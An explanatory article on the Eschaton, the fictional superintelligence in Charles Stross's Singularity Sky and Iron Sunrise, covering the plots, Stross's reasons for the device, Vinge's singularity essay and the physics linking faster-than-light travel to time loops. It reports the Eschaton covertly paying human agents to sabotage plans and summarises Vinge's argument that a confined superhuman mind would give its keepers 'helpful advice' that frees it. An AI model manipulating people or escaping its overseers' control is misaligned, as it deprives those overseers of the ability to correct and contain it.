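# The Eschaton in Charles Stross's Singularity Sky and Iron Sunrise: an artificial superintelligence that forbids time travel

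## What is the Eschaton, and what happens in the two novels?

The Eschaton is a fictional artificial superintelligence, a machine mind far beyond human ability, in the British writer Charles Stross's science fiction novels *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004). Its name is a theological term for the final state of the world. In the novels' history, it comes into being in the twenty-first century and moves nine tenths of humanity from Earth to distant planets in a single day. Its one prohibition is against violating causality, which means making an effect come before its cause, anywhere in its own past. It destroys those who try. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and their societies range from anarchies to police states.

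### Stross and his books

Stross is a native of Leeds. Lebkowsky (2003), in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, introduced him to an online forum as a former pharmacist who had taken a second degree in computing, worked for internet start-ups and then written a magazine column about Linux. Stross told the forum that *Singularity Sky* took him about three years because he was also programming for a living. He finished a first draft by 1998 under the title *Festival of Fools*. That was too close to *Ship of Fools*, a Richard Paul Russo novel published around the same time, and Stross's editor suggested a new title using the fashionable word "singularity". The small British publisher that first took the book went into liquidation before printing it, so the American edition appeared first.

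According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles*, Ace Books of New York published *Singularity Sky* in 2003 and *Iron Sunrise* in 2004, and the Science Fiction Book Club combined them in 2004 as *Timelike Diplomacy*. Some summaries wrongly put both novels in the same year, but the sequel was still due the following July when Lebkowsky opened his discussion in October 2003. In the same discussion that December, Stross (2003) said the British hardbacks were planned for May 2004 and February 2005. Both novels were shortlisted for the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction.

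Stross's novelette "Bear Trap" appeared in the magazine *Spectrum SF* in January 2000, three years before the first novel, and was reprinted in his collection *Toast*. The blog post *Birthday Review* (2019) counts it as his only story in the Eschaton universe besides the novels. Sauve, in *Toast, Charles Stross*, places it only "loosely" in a variant of that universe, which seems the safer description given how early it appeared. Stross also planned a third novel that would have returned to the setting of *Singularity Sky* about ten years later. In 2010 he explained on his blog that he had dropped it because mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the universe "broken".

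Stross's best-known novel about a singularity, *Accelerando* (2005), is not part of the series, though its similar subject can cause confusion. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), a column on a personal website, begins its review of *Iron Sunrise* by mistakenly placing the arrival of the Eschaton in *Accelerando*. Stross had written to Lebkowsky's forum in November 2003 that *Accelerando* "is not connected to Singularity Sky/Iron Sunrise", and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists it as a separate title.

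### How the Eschaton appears

In astrophysics a singularity is the heart of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Futurists borrowed the word for a point at which technology and society change so much that people from before it could not understand what came after, as Paul Lucas explains in his *Strange Horizons* review of the first novel. Those who expect such a point usually argue that once machine intelligence passes the human level, change may become too fast for anyone to foresee. According to Fourmilab's review of *Singularity Sky*, if current trends in computing continue, then around the middle of this century about $1,000 will buy a machine with the power of all the human brains now alive. The reviewer concedes that some would call this kind of projection naive, and adds that a singularity is awkward for a novelist, because science fiction works by extrapolation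 and a singularity is by definition where extrapolation fails.

Stross's two novels take place well after that point, and the characters know the event as history. Earth's population had just passed ten billion when computers began to send information into their own past along closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their starting point. A computer with access to one could, in effect, have the result of a calculation before doing the work. Artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence came within reach. Then one day, without warning, nine in ten people vanished. Lucas stresses that this happened so fast that people did not know a Singularity was under way until the Eschaton made itself known by taking most of them away.

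Reviewers disagree about which caused the other. Lucas writes that the Singularity created the Eschaton, while Publishers Weekly's 2003 review of *Singularity Sky* says that the Eschaton triggered the Singularity. Lucas's order is the natural reading, but the other is not clearly a mistake, because a being that can act on its own past might well have helped create itself.

The people who remain on Earth find a message on their computer networks and on new monuments on Earth and other planets of the inner Solar System. Fourmilab prints it as three numbered lines. In the first, the Eschaton gives its name and denies being humanity's god. In the second, it claims human beings as its ancestors and places itself in their future. The third is an order: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

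An event's past light cone is the set of all earlier events from which light could have reached it. Since nothing ordinary travels faster than light, it contains everything that could have influenced that event. The Eschaton's "historic light cone" is therefore the region of space and time that could have contributed to its existence. Because the Eschaton lives in humanity's future, this region includes all of human history so far. The Eschaton is forbidding people to change the past events that produced it. It gives no reason and describes no penalty. The wording is also a joke, because the Eschaton denies being a god but phrases its order like one of the Ten Commandments. Lucas catches this when he calls the rule a "divine commandment."

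Earth loses nine billion people and most of its economy overnight, and its nation-states give way to some 15,000 self-governing communities, many of them anarchist. The Internet Engineering Task Force, in reality the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, eventually takes over the charitable side of the United Nations. The new UN is much looser than the old one, and only about 900 of the communities belong to it.

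About a century later, Earth's engineers build starships that jump from place to place faster than light. One of the first expeditions goes to Barnard's Star, a near neighbour of the Sun, and finds descendants of some of the missing people. The Eschaton had sent the missing people through wormholes, shortcuts through spacetime that also led back in time by one year for every light-year of distance. Settlers sent to a planet 200 light-years away arrived 200 years before they left. A radio signal they sent home on landing would have taken 200 years to reach Earth, arriving only on the day they disappeared. Colonies far from Earth have therefore had much longer to develop than those nearby, and travellers who reach one for the first time may find a society with centuries of history.

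Further expeditions find more colonies, spread over about 6,000 light-years. Each has a monument with the same message. In some places, explorers also find traces of civilisations that ignored the message, and of the exploding stars and falling asteroids that destroyed them.

The Eschaton had made its settlers' planets habitable, which *Birthday Review* offers as the reason so many of the worlds in the books seem alike and rather bland. It also gave the settlers cornucopia machines, molecular assemblers that take matter apart into atoms and rebuild it as almost any object they have a pattern for, or as a copy of an object placed inside. A colony with one need not go short of food, tools or medicine, and can rebuild an industrial civilisation within a few generations. The Fourmilab reviewer concludes that colonies which sank into barbarism or endless war mostly did so because of bad ideas,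 since they had no excuse in their surroundings. This is one reader's inference, but it fits the first novel, in which the main society deliberately smashed its cornucopia machine.

Sources disagree about how long after the Singularity the novels take place, though the difference doesn't affect either plot. Strange Horizons' reviewer dates the Singularity to the late twenty-first century and *Singularity Sky* to some three hundred years later, which would be the late twenty-fourth. Publishers Weekly's review of *Iron Sunrise* also puts the sequel in the twenty-fourth century. Other summaries put the first novel in the early twenty-third, only about 150 years after the Singularity. The story implies a gap of at least 140 years, because a century passes before the starships fly and a character in *Singularity Sky* mentions forty years of fruitless talks with one of the colonies. A gap of 150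 years is therefore possible, but it leaves only about a decade for exploring thousands of light-years, so the longer estimate seems more plausible.

### *Singularity Sky*

The first novel concerns the New Republic, an authoritarian state of a few planets whose rulers restrict most of the population to nineteenth-century technology. Its remotest colony, Rochard's World, is visited by the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, which run as software and need no bodies. The Festival collects information, and it announces itself by dropping telephones from orbit. Kara.Reviews' *Singularity Sky* quotes the novel's first sentence, in which "a rain of telephones" comes down on the cobblestones of the colony's capital. The Festival offers anyone who picks one up whatever they ask for in exchange for telling it something it does not know. Burya Rubenstein, a revolutionary exiled to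 the colony by the government, trades a political essay for a cornucopia machine. Within days nobody on Rochard's World needs to work, the rebels have advanced weapons, and the governor is losing control.

The rulers of the New Republic take this for an invasion and prepare a war fleet at their capital, forty light-years away. They plan to use time travel to take the Festival by surprise. A ship that can travel faster than light can also, on a suitable route, return before it set out. The admirals mean to send the fleet about four thousand years into the future before it turns towards Rochard's World. The Eschaton has forbidden such time travel. If it punished the attempt by blowing up a star, the inhabitants of many neighbouring planets would have to flee.

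Two people from Earth are trying to stop them. Rachel Mansour is an agent of the UN's disarmament committee, about 150 years old, though medicine keeps her looking like a woman in her twenties. Martin Springfield is a freelance engineer whom the New Republic's admiralty has hired to improve its flagship's engines. Rachel recruits Martin to watch for signs of the time-travel plan. She doesn't know that for about ten years he has also done paid work for a patron called Herman, the name the Eschaton, or some part of it, uses with its human agents. Herman has told Martin to damage the plan just enough to make it look unworkable.

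Martin does so by planting an error of sixteen microseconds in the code that controls the ship's drive. The fleet makes its long detour through the future and still arrives slightly late, and the Festival's automated defenders release self-replicating machines that eat the warships. The sabotage nearly gets Martin killed before the battle. An ambitious young secret policeman arrests him as a spy, the ship's officers stage a sham court-martial to trap Rachel, and she fights her way out with him to a lifeboat built by her portable cornucopia machine. By then the two have fallen in love. On Rochard's World they find that Rubenstein's revolution has failed as thoroughly as the government has, because people who have everything they want need neither a political party nor a duke. The Festival moves on to another system. Part of the population returns to the old order, and Martin and Rachel open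 a small shop for the rest until they can get a passage home.

The Eschaton stays offstage throughout. Its only visible act is to hire an engineer, and the people it thwarts have no reason to suspect that anyone interfered.

### *Iron Sunrise*

The sequel follows Rachel and Martin, now married, into a different crisis. The sun of Moscow, a prosperous and unremarkable planet, explodes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the blast as an artificial supernova, but Fourmilab's reviewer puts its energy at about a hundredth of a supernova's, still enough to kill everyone on the planet at once and destroy the planet within an hour. Stars like the Sun do not explode unaided, so someone did this on purpose, apparently with a device that violates causality, and therefore broke the Eschaton's one rule.

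Suspicion falls on New Dresden, a planet that had been in a trade dispute with Moscow. Moscow had kept warships as a deterrent. They travel slower than light, at four fifths of its speed according to Publishers Weekly, and are almost impossible to detect on the way. They set off automatically in retaliation and will reach New Dresden in about thirty-five years. The planet has eight hundred million inhabitants, and the UN is convinced that it is innocent.

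The ships will turn back only if they receive the right codes from Moscow's surviving ambassadors, who were serving on other planets when their own was destroyed. Two ambassadors together can recall the attack, and three can send a different code that makes it irrevocable. Someone is assassinating the ambassadors, and once fewer than two are left, nobody will be able to call the ships off. The UN sends Rachel, with Martin, to keep the remaining ambassadors alive and find out who is behind the killings.

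The novel's other main character is Victoria Strowger, a teenager who hates her name and calls herself Wednesday. She grew up on a space station belonging to Moscow's system, with an invisible friend called Herman who talks to her through implants. He gives her advice and help, and occasionally asks for a favour in return. *Birthday Review* observes that anyone who has read *Singularity Sky* knows at once who Herman is, while Wednesday works it out only gradually and never quite completely. Her position is much like Martin's, but he took the job as an adult and for money, while Herman has been with her since childhood.

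Just before the crew evacuates the station ahead of the blast, Herman sends Wednesday on one last errand to find a hidden piece of information. She escapes with her family to an asteroid settlement in another system, where strangers try to seize her. She gets away and comes home to find her family dead. With Herman's help she boards an interstellar liner bound for New Dresden. Rachel and Martin are on the same ship, along with a veteran political blogger named Frank and a group of the ReMastered. The ReMastered are a totalitarian movement that wants to replace the Eschaton with a god of its own, and those aboard want to know what Wednesday found on the station.

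## Why did Stross put a godlike machine into a space opera?

Stross had wanted to write a space opera, a story of starships, empires and battles across the galaxy, since the early 1990s, and he put the Eschaton in *Singularity Sky* for two reasons. It was "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", and it let his ships travel faster than light without effects coming before their causes. He gave these reasons in the autumn of 2003, when the novelist Cory Doctorow, who led the discussion on Lebkowsky's forum, asked him how he explained the book to people who were baffled by his one-line pitch. Stross said he told them it was a critique of conservatism. He then described how he had assembled the book, and mentioned the Eschaton late, among "a few other random factors".

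Stross was mainly interested in the New Republic and its politics, but to set them in space he first had to explain why human beings were still running things. The Eschaton, which gives the series its name, began as that explanation.

### The wall across the future

"Vingean" refers to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled first using the word "singularity" for his idea at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He set out the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

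Vinge expected humanity to create minds greater than its own within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. These minds might be computers, large networks, people working very closely with machines, or people whose brains biologists had improved. They would then speed up progress, including the creation of still cleverer minds in still less time. Vinge's best analogy was the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this much faster than people would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.

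Novelists have trouble writing about life after the singularity because present-day humans couldn't understand it. Vinge told Lightspeed that Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Present-day humans trying to understand the world after the singularity are in the goldfish's position, not Twain's.

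Vinge thought science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel this. Those who seriously tried to work out what technology would do ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their own extrapolations reached it soon. He regretted that even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to a posthuman age. A space opera needs people to remain human long enough to settle the stars, and on Vinge's timetable they have a few decades.

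Vinge also argued against the easiest ways for a writer to avoid the singularity. He thought laws against thinking machines, like those in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, would fail because automation's military and economic advantages are so great that a ban only ensures somebody else builds the machines first. Locking the machine up would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He allowed that the singularity might never come, in which case computer hardware would stop improving before anything "woke up", and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress.

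### Vinge's solution and Stross's

Vinge needed a solution for his own fiction, and in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he changed the laws of physics. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the novel's galaxy as divided into four concentric Zones of Thought. In the innermost, the Unthinking Depths, even human-level intelligence is impossible. The Slow Zone, which contains Earth, is next. People can think there, but no ship can outrun light. Faster-than-light travel works in the Beyond, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost zone, the Transcend. The plot centres on one such mind, which wakes after five billion years and begins to destroy civilisations by the million.

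This turns Vinge's singularity from a barrier in time into a border in space. He told Lightspeed that the Zones let him show in a single universe what he could otherwise have shown only as a progression through history. Ordinary people can live on one side of the border, with gods on the other, for as long as the story requires.

The drawback is that Vinge's Zones are a law of nature that exists for the author's convenience. He openly called the idea "a magical assumption", and he told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". Readers have mostly forgiven him because he sticks to his rule. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), which discusses an earlier story in the same setting, he escaped rigid extrapolation while staying internally consistent. The rule also limits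 what anyone in the inner zones can achieve. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, takes place entirely within that limit, and *A Finite Future* (2011) remarks on how unusual it is for technological progress to turn out to be finite in a big space opera.

Stross credits *A Fire Upon the Deep* with showing him the difficulty of fitting superintelligence into space opera, but he left intelligence free to grow anywhere. In his universe the singularity has already happened, and the superintelligence could go anywhere but chooses to keep out of the way. He recalled on his blog in 2010 that he had needed varied human colonies scattered over a large volume of space, with fast ships to connect them. The Eschaton supplies the colonies in a single day. Because it also sends the settlers back in time, their societies differ in age as well as politics, which helps Stross put a backward empire and an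 advanced Earth in the same book.

Faster-than-light ships could let people rewrite history, a problem many writers ignore. Stross solves it with the Eschaton, a very powerful being that forbids changing the past in order to protect its own existence. The solution is neat because it also gives the Eschaton a motive it would otherwise lack.

The Eschaton's ban on causality violation may have a further benefit, though Stross did not claim it in 2003. It stops any later computer from using closed timelike curves to surpass people, as the first ones did. This would help explain why colonies with cornucopia machines and centuries of history do not each produce their own Eschaton. Vinge's objection to bans does not apply here, because he assumed that a rival would always be free to ignore the law, and the Eschaton can destroy its rivals.

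The difference between the two solutions matters most to the plot, because people can break the Eschaton's rule, or at least try, while nobody in Vinge's Slow Zone can break the speed limit. Both of Stross's novels begin with somebody trying to break the rule or appearing to have succeeded.

But a superintelligence that chooses its limits is harder to believe in than a region of space that imposes them. Vinge's essay gives some reasons for doubt. He thought the singularity might lead to humanity's physical extinction, which was perhaps not the worst possibility, and he asked readers to think of how people treat animals. He also mentioned the mathematician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which one treats one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself. He found it wonderful, but reported that most of his friends did not believe it. The Eschaton's interest in its own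 survival explains the ban on time travel, but not the habitable planets and the free cornucopia machines. For those, Stross asks readers to accept something close to Good's rule.

The Eschaton also weakens the suspense. Because it could end the plot at any moment, readers can reasonably ask why it doesn't, and Stross has to keep it offstage and working through hired agents. When it does speak, it needs a recognizable personality. Broderick (2012), writing on the singularity in fiction and philosophy, compares what may lie beyond the singularity to the angels of the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, whose embrace would kill a human being. Herman, by contrast, gives Wednesday advice. Readers can follow a conversation with Herman, but it loses some of the strangeness that made the singularity a problem in the first place.

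When another member of the forum asked how plausible *Singularity Sky* was, Stross replied "not very", because the book permits faster-than-light travel and relies on a "very strongly anthropic force" to hold things together. By this he seems to have meant a power that arranges the universe to suit human beings. He thought *Accelerando* more rigorous, because it starts close to the present and follows events through the singularity instead of skipping it. Vinge told Lightspeed that *Accelerando* was probably "the most courageous walkthrough" of the singularity in fiction. Vinge also noted Stross's admission that by the 2070s, where the book's timeline ends, Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what such a world would be like.

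None of this is a prediction. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes an essay in which Stross said he expected neither a fast nor a slow take-off of machine intelligence, only "increasingly solicitous machines" that respond to people's needs. He wrote that eight years after the first novel appeared, and he may have thought differently in the 1990s. But even in 2003, he told the forum that the singularity was only one reason the future had become hard to write about, and he gave as much weight to the mobile phone and the splitting of Western culture into many ways of life.

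### A fleet without an enemy

Singularity Sky grew out of Stross's irritation with other people's space operas. In a May 2013 blog post, "Crib sheet: Singularity Sky", he recalled that he had been reading too much David Weber, an American military science fiction author whose space fleets fight much as Nelson's navy did. He disliked the political systems in such books and wondered why the opposing fleets were always so well matched. In a galaxy full of different societies, he thought, a wooden warship should sometimes meet a nuclear submarine.

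Stross modeled his own mismatched war on the voyage of the Russian Baltic Fleet in 1904 and 1905. Russia was at war with Japan, which was besieging the Russian base at Port Arthur in China. The fleet set out to relieve the base, a voyage of some 18,000 miles, with raw crews and many untried ships. In the North Sea the Russians fired on British fishing boats, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Port Arthur surrendered while the fleet was still on its way, and the Japanese destroyed most of the fleet in the Tsushima Strait in May 1905. Stross told the forum that the episode was one of the most bizarre and tragic in modern military history, and one of the funniest.

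The New Republic's fleet closely repeats the Russian voyage, including an early attack on another state's civilian ships. Its nominal commander, Admiral Kurtz, is an aged war hero with dementia who believes he is pregnant with an elephant. The fleet's detour four thousand years into the future looks like Stross's equivalent of the route around Africa, although the Russians had no choice about taking theirs.

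Stross's first draft of the voyage had no Festival in it, which left the fleet with nobody to fight, and he told the forum that it "didn't work". According to his 2013 post, he raised the problem with friends in August 1997, in a pub in Leith where they had gone to get away from the performers and tourists who fill Edinburgh during festival season. He was thinking of Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession*, in which a very advanced civilisation encounters an object it can't understand, and he asked for a threat that the New Republic's navy couldn't understand. A friend suggested using the festival as the threat.

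Stross cut much of what he had written and began the novel again with telephones falling from orbit, an image that came to him because he had just bought his first mobile phone. The travelling civilisation, the Festival, is a running joke about arts festivals. It brings a Fringe that makes art out of whatever planet it is visiting, a troupe of dangerous Mimes, and a species called the Critics, who pay for their passage with commentary. The Festival needed people to deal with when it arrived, so Stross added the revolutionaries on Rochard's World. He wrote three drafts and, by his own estimate, discarded text equal to about 140 per cent of the published novel's length.

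Stross told the pub story from memory sixteen years later, but at least one early reader recognised the source without help. Oblomovka's blog post *near future science fiction* describes reading the unpublished novel from a CD-ROM that Stross handed out as a business card. The blogger took the invaders to be based on "the cultural flotsam of the Edinburgh Festival" and their opponents to be the Imperial Russian Navy. The book was then still called *Festival of Fools*, and the title *Singularity Sky* was planned only for the United States.

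The old title suited the book Stross had described to the forum, in which the Festival confronts the New Republic and both sides look foolish. The new title draws attention to the background event, and so to the Eschaton, and may have led some readers to expect a different novel. In 2003 Stross thought he had failed to tie the characters' ending to the argument between conservatism and modernity, and in 2010 he called the novel "quirky but not well-plotted".

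In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), Stross gave a broader reason why a British author might struggle to write a straight-faced space opera. He argued that the genre grew up around empires, and that writing it without irony takes "a very particular kind of brash self-confidence" that Britain lost with its own empire. He was speaking about the genre and did not mention the Eschaton, but his first novel does have an empire in it, and the Eschaton, the only power that could rule the galaxy, shows no interest in doing so.

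### The name

In Christian theology the *eschaton*, from the Greek for "last", is the end of history, when God's purposes will be complete. The philosopher Eric Voegelin brought the term into political argument in *The New Science of Politics* (1952), where he wrote that modern mass movements had tried to produce the promised perfection in this world instead of the next. He called this making the eschaton "immanent", meaning present within the world. American conservatives turned the idea into a slogan, "Don't immanentize the eschaton", which the journalist William F. Buckley helped to popularise and young activists wore on badges. Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson made fun of the slogan in their *Illuminatus!* novels of 1975, which open by announcing that somebody has finally immanentized the eschaton.

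When Stross explained the machine's purpose in 2003, he did not say where he got its name, so any link with the slogan is a reader's inference. The inference is tempting because his novels take the phrase literally. The last thing in history has appeared inside history, left its instructions on a monument, and denied being God. But Voegelin was criticizing people who try to bring perfection into the world by force. That description fits the ReMastered of *Iron Sunrise*, who are working to build a god, much better than the Eschaton.

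## Why does faster-than-light travel put causality at risk?

Tom Rivlin (2014), reviewing *Singularity Sky* for Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper, enjoyed the novel's "gleeful dissection" of how faster-than-light travel leads to time travel. The connection comes from special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, and requires only school arithmetic to follow.

### Whose "now"?

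Light passes every steadily moving observer at the same speed, however fast the observer is going. As a result, two observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and neither is mistaken. Physicists call this the relativity of simultaneity. An observer's frame of reference, or frame, is the set of dates and positions that the observer assigns to events.

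Suppose a ship leaves Earth in year 0 at 0.8c, or 80% of the speed of light. A moving clock runs slow, and at that speed it runs at √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its normal rate. In year 10 by Earth's calendar, the ship is eight light-years away and its clock reads 6 years. But the crew can equally regard themselves as standing still while Earth recedes at 0.8c, in which case Earth's clock runs slow. When their own clock reads 6 years, they calculate that Earth's reads 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 years.

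Both sides can check this with radar. Earth sends a pulse in year 2, which bounces off the ship and returns in year 18. The pulse took as long to go out as to come back, so Earth dates the bounce to year 10, halfway between. An observer on Earth with a telescope would see the ship's clock reading 6 at the bounce. The crew send their own pulse when their clock reads 1.2. It bounces off Earth when Earth's clock reads 3.6 and returns when the ship's clock reads 10.8, so the crew date the bounce to 6 on their own clock, also halfway between. Both sides have allowed for the time light takes, so the delay does not explain the disagreement.

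The disagreement has a limit. A flash of light spreads in all directions, and on a diagram with time running upwards it traces a cone, called the future light cone of the event where it started. This cone contains everything the event can influence at light speed or less. The matching cone below it is the event's past light cone.

If two events are further apart in years than in light-years, one lies inside the other's light cone and every observer agrees which came first. If they are further apart in light-years, neither could have affected the other without something travelling faster than light, and observers moving at different speeds may disagree about their order. When the ship's clock reads 6, the ship is eight light-years away by Earth's measurements, and Earth's years 3.6 and 10 both fall outside the ship's light cones. As long as nothing travels faster than light, it makes no practical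 difference which of them is "now".

### An answer before the question

If both sides have transmitters whose messages arrive instantly, Earth can send the ship a question in year 10. The message is instantaneous in Earth's frame, so it arrives when the ship's clock reads 6. The crew answer at once. Their transmitter works the same way, so the reply is instantaneous in the ship's frame, where the moment on Earth that matches 6 on the ship's clock is year 3.6. The reply reaches Earth 6.4 years before Earth sends the question.

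| Event | Year by Earth's calendar | Year by the ship's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Earth sends the question | 10 | 16.7 |
| The question reaches the ship, and the crew reply | 10 | 6 |
| The reply reaches Earth | 3.6 | 6 |

Each message is instantaneous by its sender's calendar, but together they let the crew's reply reach Earth before Earth sends its question. If the reply is "don't ask" and Earth obeys, Earth never sends the question and the crew have nothing to answer.

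Slower messages can also let a reply arrive before its question is sent. If each side's messages travel at twice the speed of light in the sender's own frame, this ship's reply arrives at the moment Earth sends its question, and faster messages make it arrive earlier. A slower ship needs faster messages, but for any message speed above that of light, some ship is fast enough for this to happen.

Drives that bend space have the same problem. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble, with space contracting in front of it and expanding behind, in which a ship could cross any distance quickly without overtaking the light beside it. According to Lobo and Crawford, in *Time, Closed Timelike Curves and Causality*, Alcubierre's bubble makes no time loop by itself, but Allen Everett showed that a simple modification does. A related proposal, Krasnikov's tube, needs only a second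 tube to make a loop.

### One frame for everybody

The loop depends on using two frames, so one way to prevent it would be to require every faster-than-light message, whoever sent it, to be instantaneous or slower in Earth's frame. The ship's reply would then reach Earth in year 10 at the earliest. No chain of messages could arrive before it started, because every link would take zero time or more on the same calendar. On the crew's calendar, Earth's question would still arrive 10.7 years before Earth sent it, but their reply would take 10.7 years to get back, which cancels the head start exactly.

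In *time travel ftl combat in newton wake* (2015), a contributor to a science fiction question site guessed that something similar happens in a different novel, which the contributor had not read. In this guess, a traveller who tried to jump straight back would find the drive oddly limited in that direction and would always arrive in the future light cone of the outward departure.

Earth's frame would be an arbitrary choice. A more natural choice is the one in which the radiation left over from the Big Bang looks equally warm in every direction, and Earth moves relative to it at about 370 kilometres a second. But a law of physics that singled out any frame would contradict the principle on which Einstein built relativity, that the laws are the same for all steadily moving observers. No experiment has yet found an exception to this principle.

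Stross's ships use a jump drive based on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle can appear on the far side of a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. On ordinary routes the drive carries people between stars without violating causality. But it doesn't seem to be limited to one reference frame, since the New Republic can plan to use it to arrive before it leaves. Rivlin concluded that Stross needed an artificial ban on tampering with causality, "as opposed to an inherent law of nature".

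The novels also have instant communication through entangled particles. Markus (2008), a reviewer on the Thierstein book site, points out that people must first ship the particles to both ends slower than light. In real physics, entanglement links the results of measurements but cannot carry a message. Slow shipping limits where people can use such a channel, but it doesn't determine the reference frame in which the channel is instant, so the risk to causality remains.

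### Settlers on the edge of the cone

The Eschaton sent its settlers back one year for every light-year of distance, so a radio signal sent on landing would reach Earth on the day they left. The landing therefore lies exactly on the edge of the past light cone of their departure. If the Eschaton had sent them back one more year, the signal could have warned Earth a year before they left.

Markus places the colonies "outside the light cone" of the scattering, which is slightly wrong for the landing itself but right for a long time afterwards. A colony 1,000 light-years out is founded 1,000 years before the scattering, and for its first 2,000 years no light signal can pass between it and the day of the scattering. Penguin Random House, the publisher, describes the colonies as scattered over 3,000 years and 1,000 parsecs. A thousand parsecs is about 3,260 light-years, so these figures roughly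 fit the rule of one year per light-year. They also fit the 6,000 light-years in other summaries if that is the width of the settled region.

The arrangement also keeps the colonies from interfering with one another's founding. Because all the landings lie on the same light cone, a light signal from an older colony can't reach a younger colony's planet before that colony's settlers do.

The Eschaton's wormholes are right at the threshold of becoming time machines. *Closed Timelike Curves, Singularities and Causality* (Luminet, 2021) describes a method for turning a wormhole into a time machine that the physicist Kip Thorne and his collaborators proposed in 1988. One mouth of the wormhole stays on Earth while a ship carries the other on a round trip at nearly the speed of light, which lasts 10,000 years for people on Earth and a few days or weeks for those aboard. Someone who then steps through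 the wormhole can travel up to 10,000 years into the past. To return before they left, the time difference between the mouths must be greater than the time light takes to travel between them through ordinary space. In the Eschaton's wormholes, the two are equal. A settler's light signal could therefore reach home at the instant the settler left, but anything slower would arrive later, and only something faster than light could arrive earlier.

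Faster-than-light ships remove that protection. If the colony 1,000 light-years out uses its cornucopia machines to build a starship after a century, and the voyage to Earth takes ten years, the ship arrives 890 years before the scattering, in the twelfth century. A ship launched that early would arrive before the scattering at any average speed above about 1.1c. One launched after 500 years would need to average more than 2c. One launched after 1,000 years could not arrive before the scattering, provided the drive never moves a ship backwards on Earth's calendar.

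The colonists could do this without exploiting moving frames. The wormhole had already carried them into the past, so even a drive that always went forward on Earth's calendar would take them to medieval Earth. A preferred frame would therefore not have protected the Eschaton from its own settlers, who could land among their ancestors and try to prevent its emergence. Fourmilab's example of interference that brings a ruthless response is of this kind: travelling to a time before the Eschaton emerged to stop the Singularity.

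### What a computer gains from a time loop

A closed timelike curve is the kind of path that the novels' computers used to reach their own past. A traveller on one never overtakes light. Special relativity has no natural paths of this kind. Luminet compares its light cones to ears of wheat all standing upright in a field. In general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, matter bends spacetime and tilts the cones, and if they tilt far enough along some route, the route can close on itself. The logician Kurt Gödel found an example in 1949, a rotating universe.

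General relativity does not require that causality be preserved, although Stross told Lebkowsky's forum that the Eschaton was partly a way to satisfy "general relativity's requirement that causality not be violated". The loops in time that the theory is known to allow depend on things nobody has found, such as infinitely long cylinders, a universe that rotates faster than ours or matter with negative energy. Ruling them out altogether requires adding something to the theory.

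Brun (2008), in *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems*, described how a computer could use such a loop to find a factor of a large number N. The computer can set one register, a slot in its memory, from the future. The program first reads the register. If the number there divides N, the program skips to its last step, which sends the number back to the register and prints it. If not, the program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a factor, and sends that back instead.

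Suppose N is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the register holds 5. Since 5 does not divide 91, the program searches for a factor, finds 7 and sends it back. But then the register would have held 7, not 5. Any other wrong number, or an empty register, leads to the same contradiction. If 7 or 13 arrives, the program sends the same number back, so both of these histories are consistent. (The program as Brun printed it would also accept 91, since 91 divides itself, but checking that the number is smaller than N rules this out.) A factor therefore has to arrive, and it arrives before the computer has done any searching.

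The program must include the search even though the computer never carries it out. Brun compares the program with an old story about an inventor who receives the plans for a time machine from her older self, builds it, and eventually sends the plans back. That history is consistent, but so is one in which no plans arrive and she never builds anything. The search rules out a history in which the computer receives no answer, because the computer would then find one and send it back.

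Brun saw a loophole in this. For a large enough N, the search would outlast the universe, so the computer would never send anything and no contradiction would arise. His solution was to have the program repeatedly halve the range of candidates, looking for a message from the future at every stage. For a 200-digit number, about 330 halvings narrow the full range to a single candidate.

Another way to avoid the long search is to have the computer send back the next candidate whenever the number that arrives does not divide 91, returning to 2 after 90. If 5 arrived, the computer would send back 6, and if 6 arrived, it would send back 7. Only 7 and 13 would go back unchanged, so only they can arrive.

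Besides factoring, the method works for any problem where a computer can quickly recognise a right answer, however hard the answer is to find. Brun argued that it extends further, to a class called PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, such as whether the first player can always force a win in certain games. Using a consistency condition that the physicist David Deutsch had proposed, Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved that a computer with a closed timelike curve, whether ordinary or quantum, can efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE and no others. It still couldn't tell, for every program, whether that program would ever stop.

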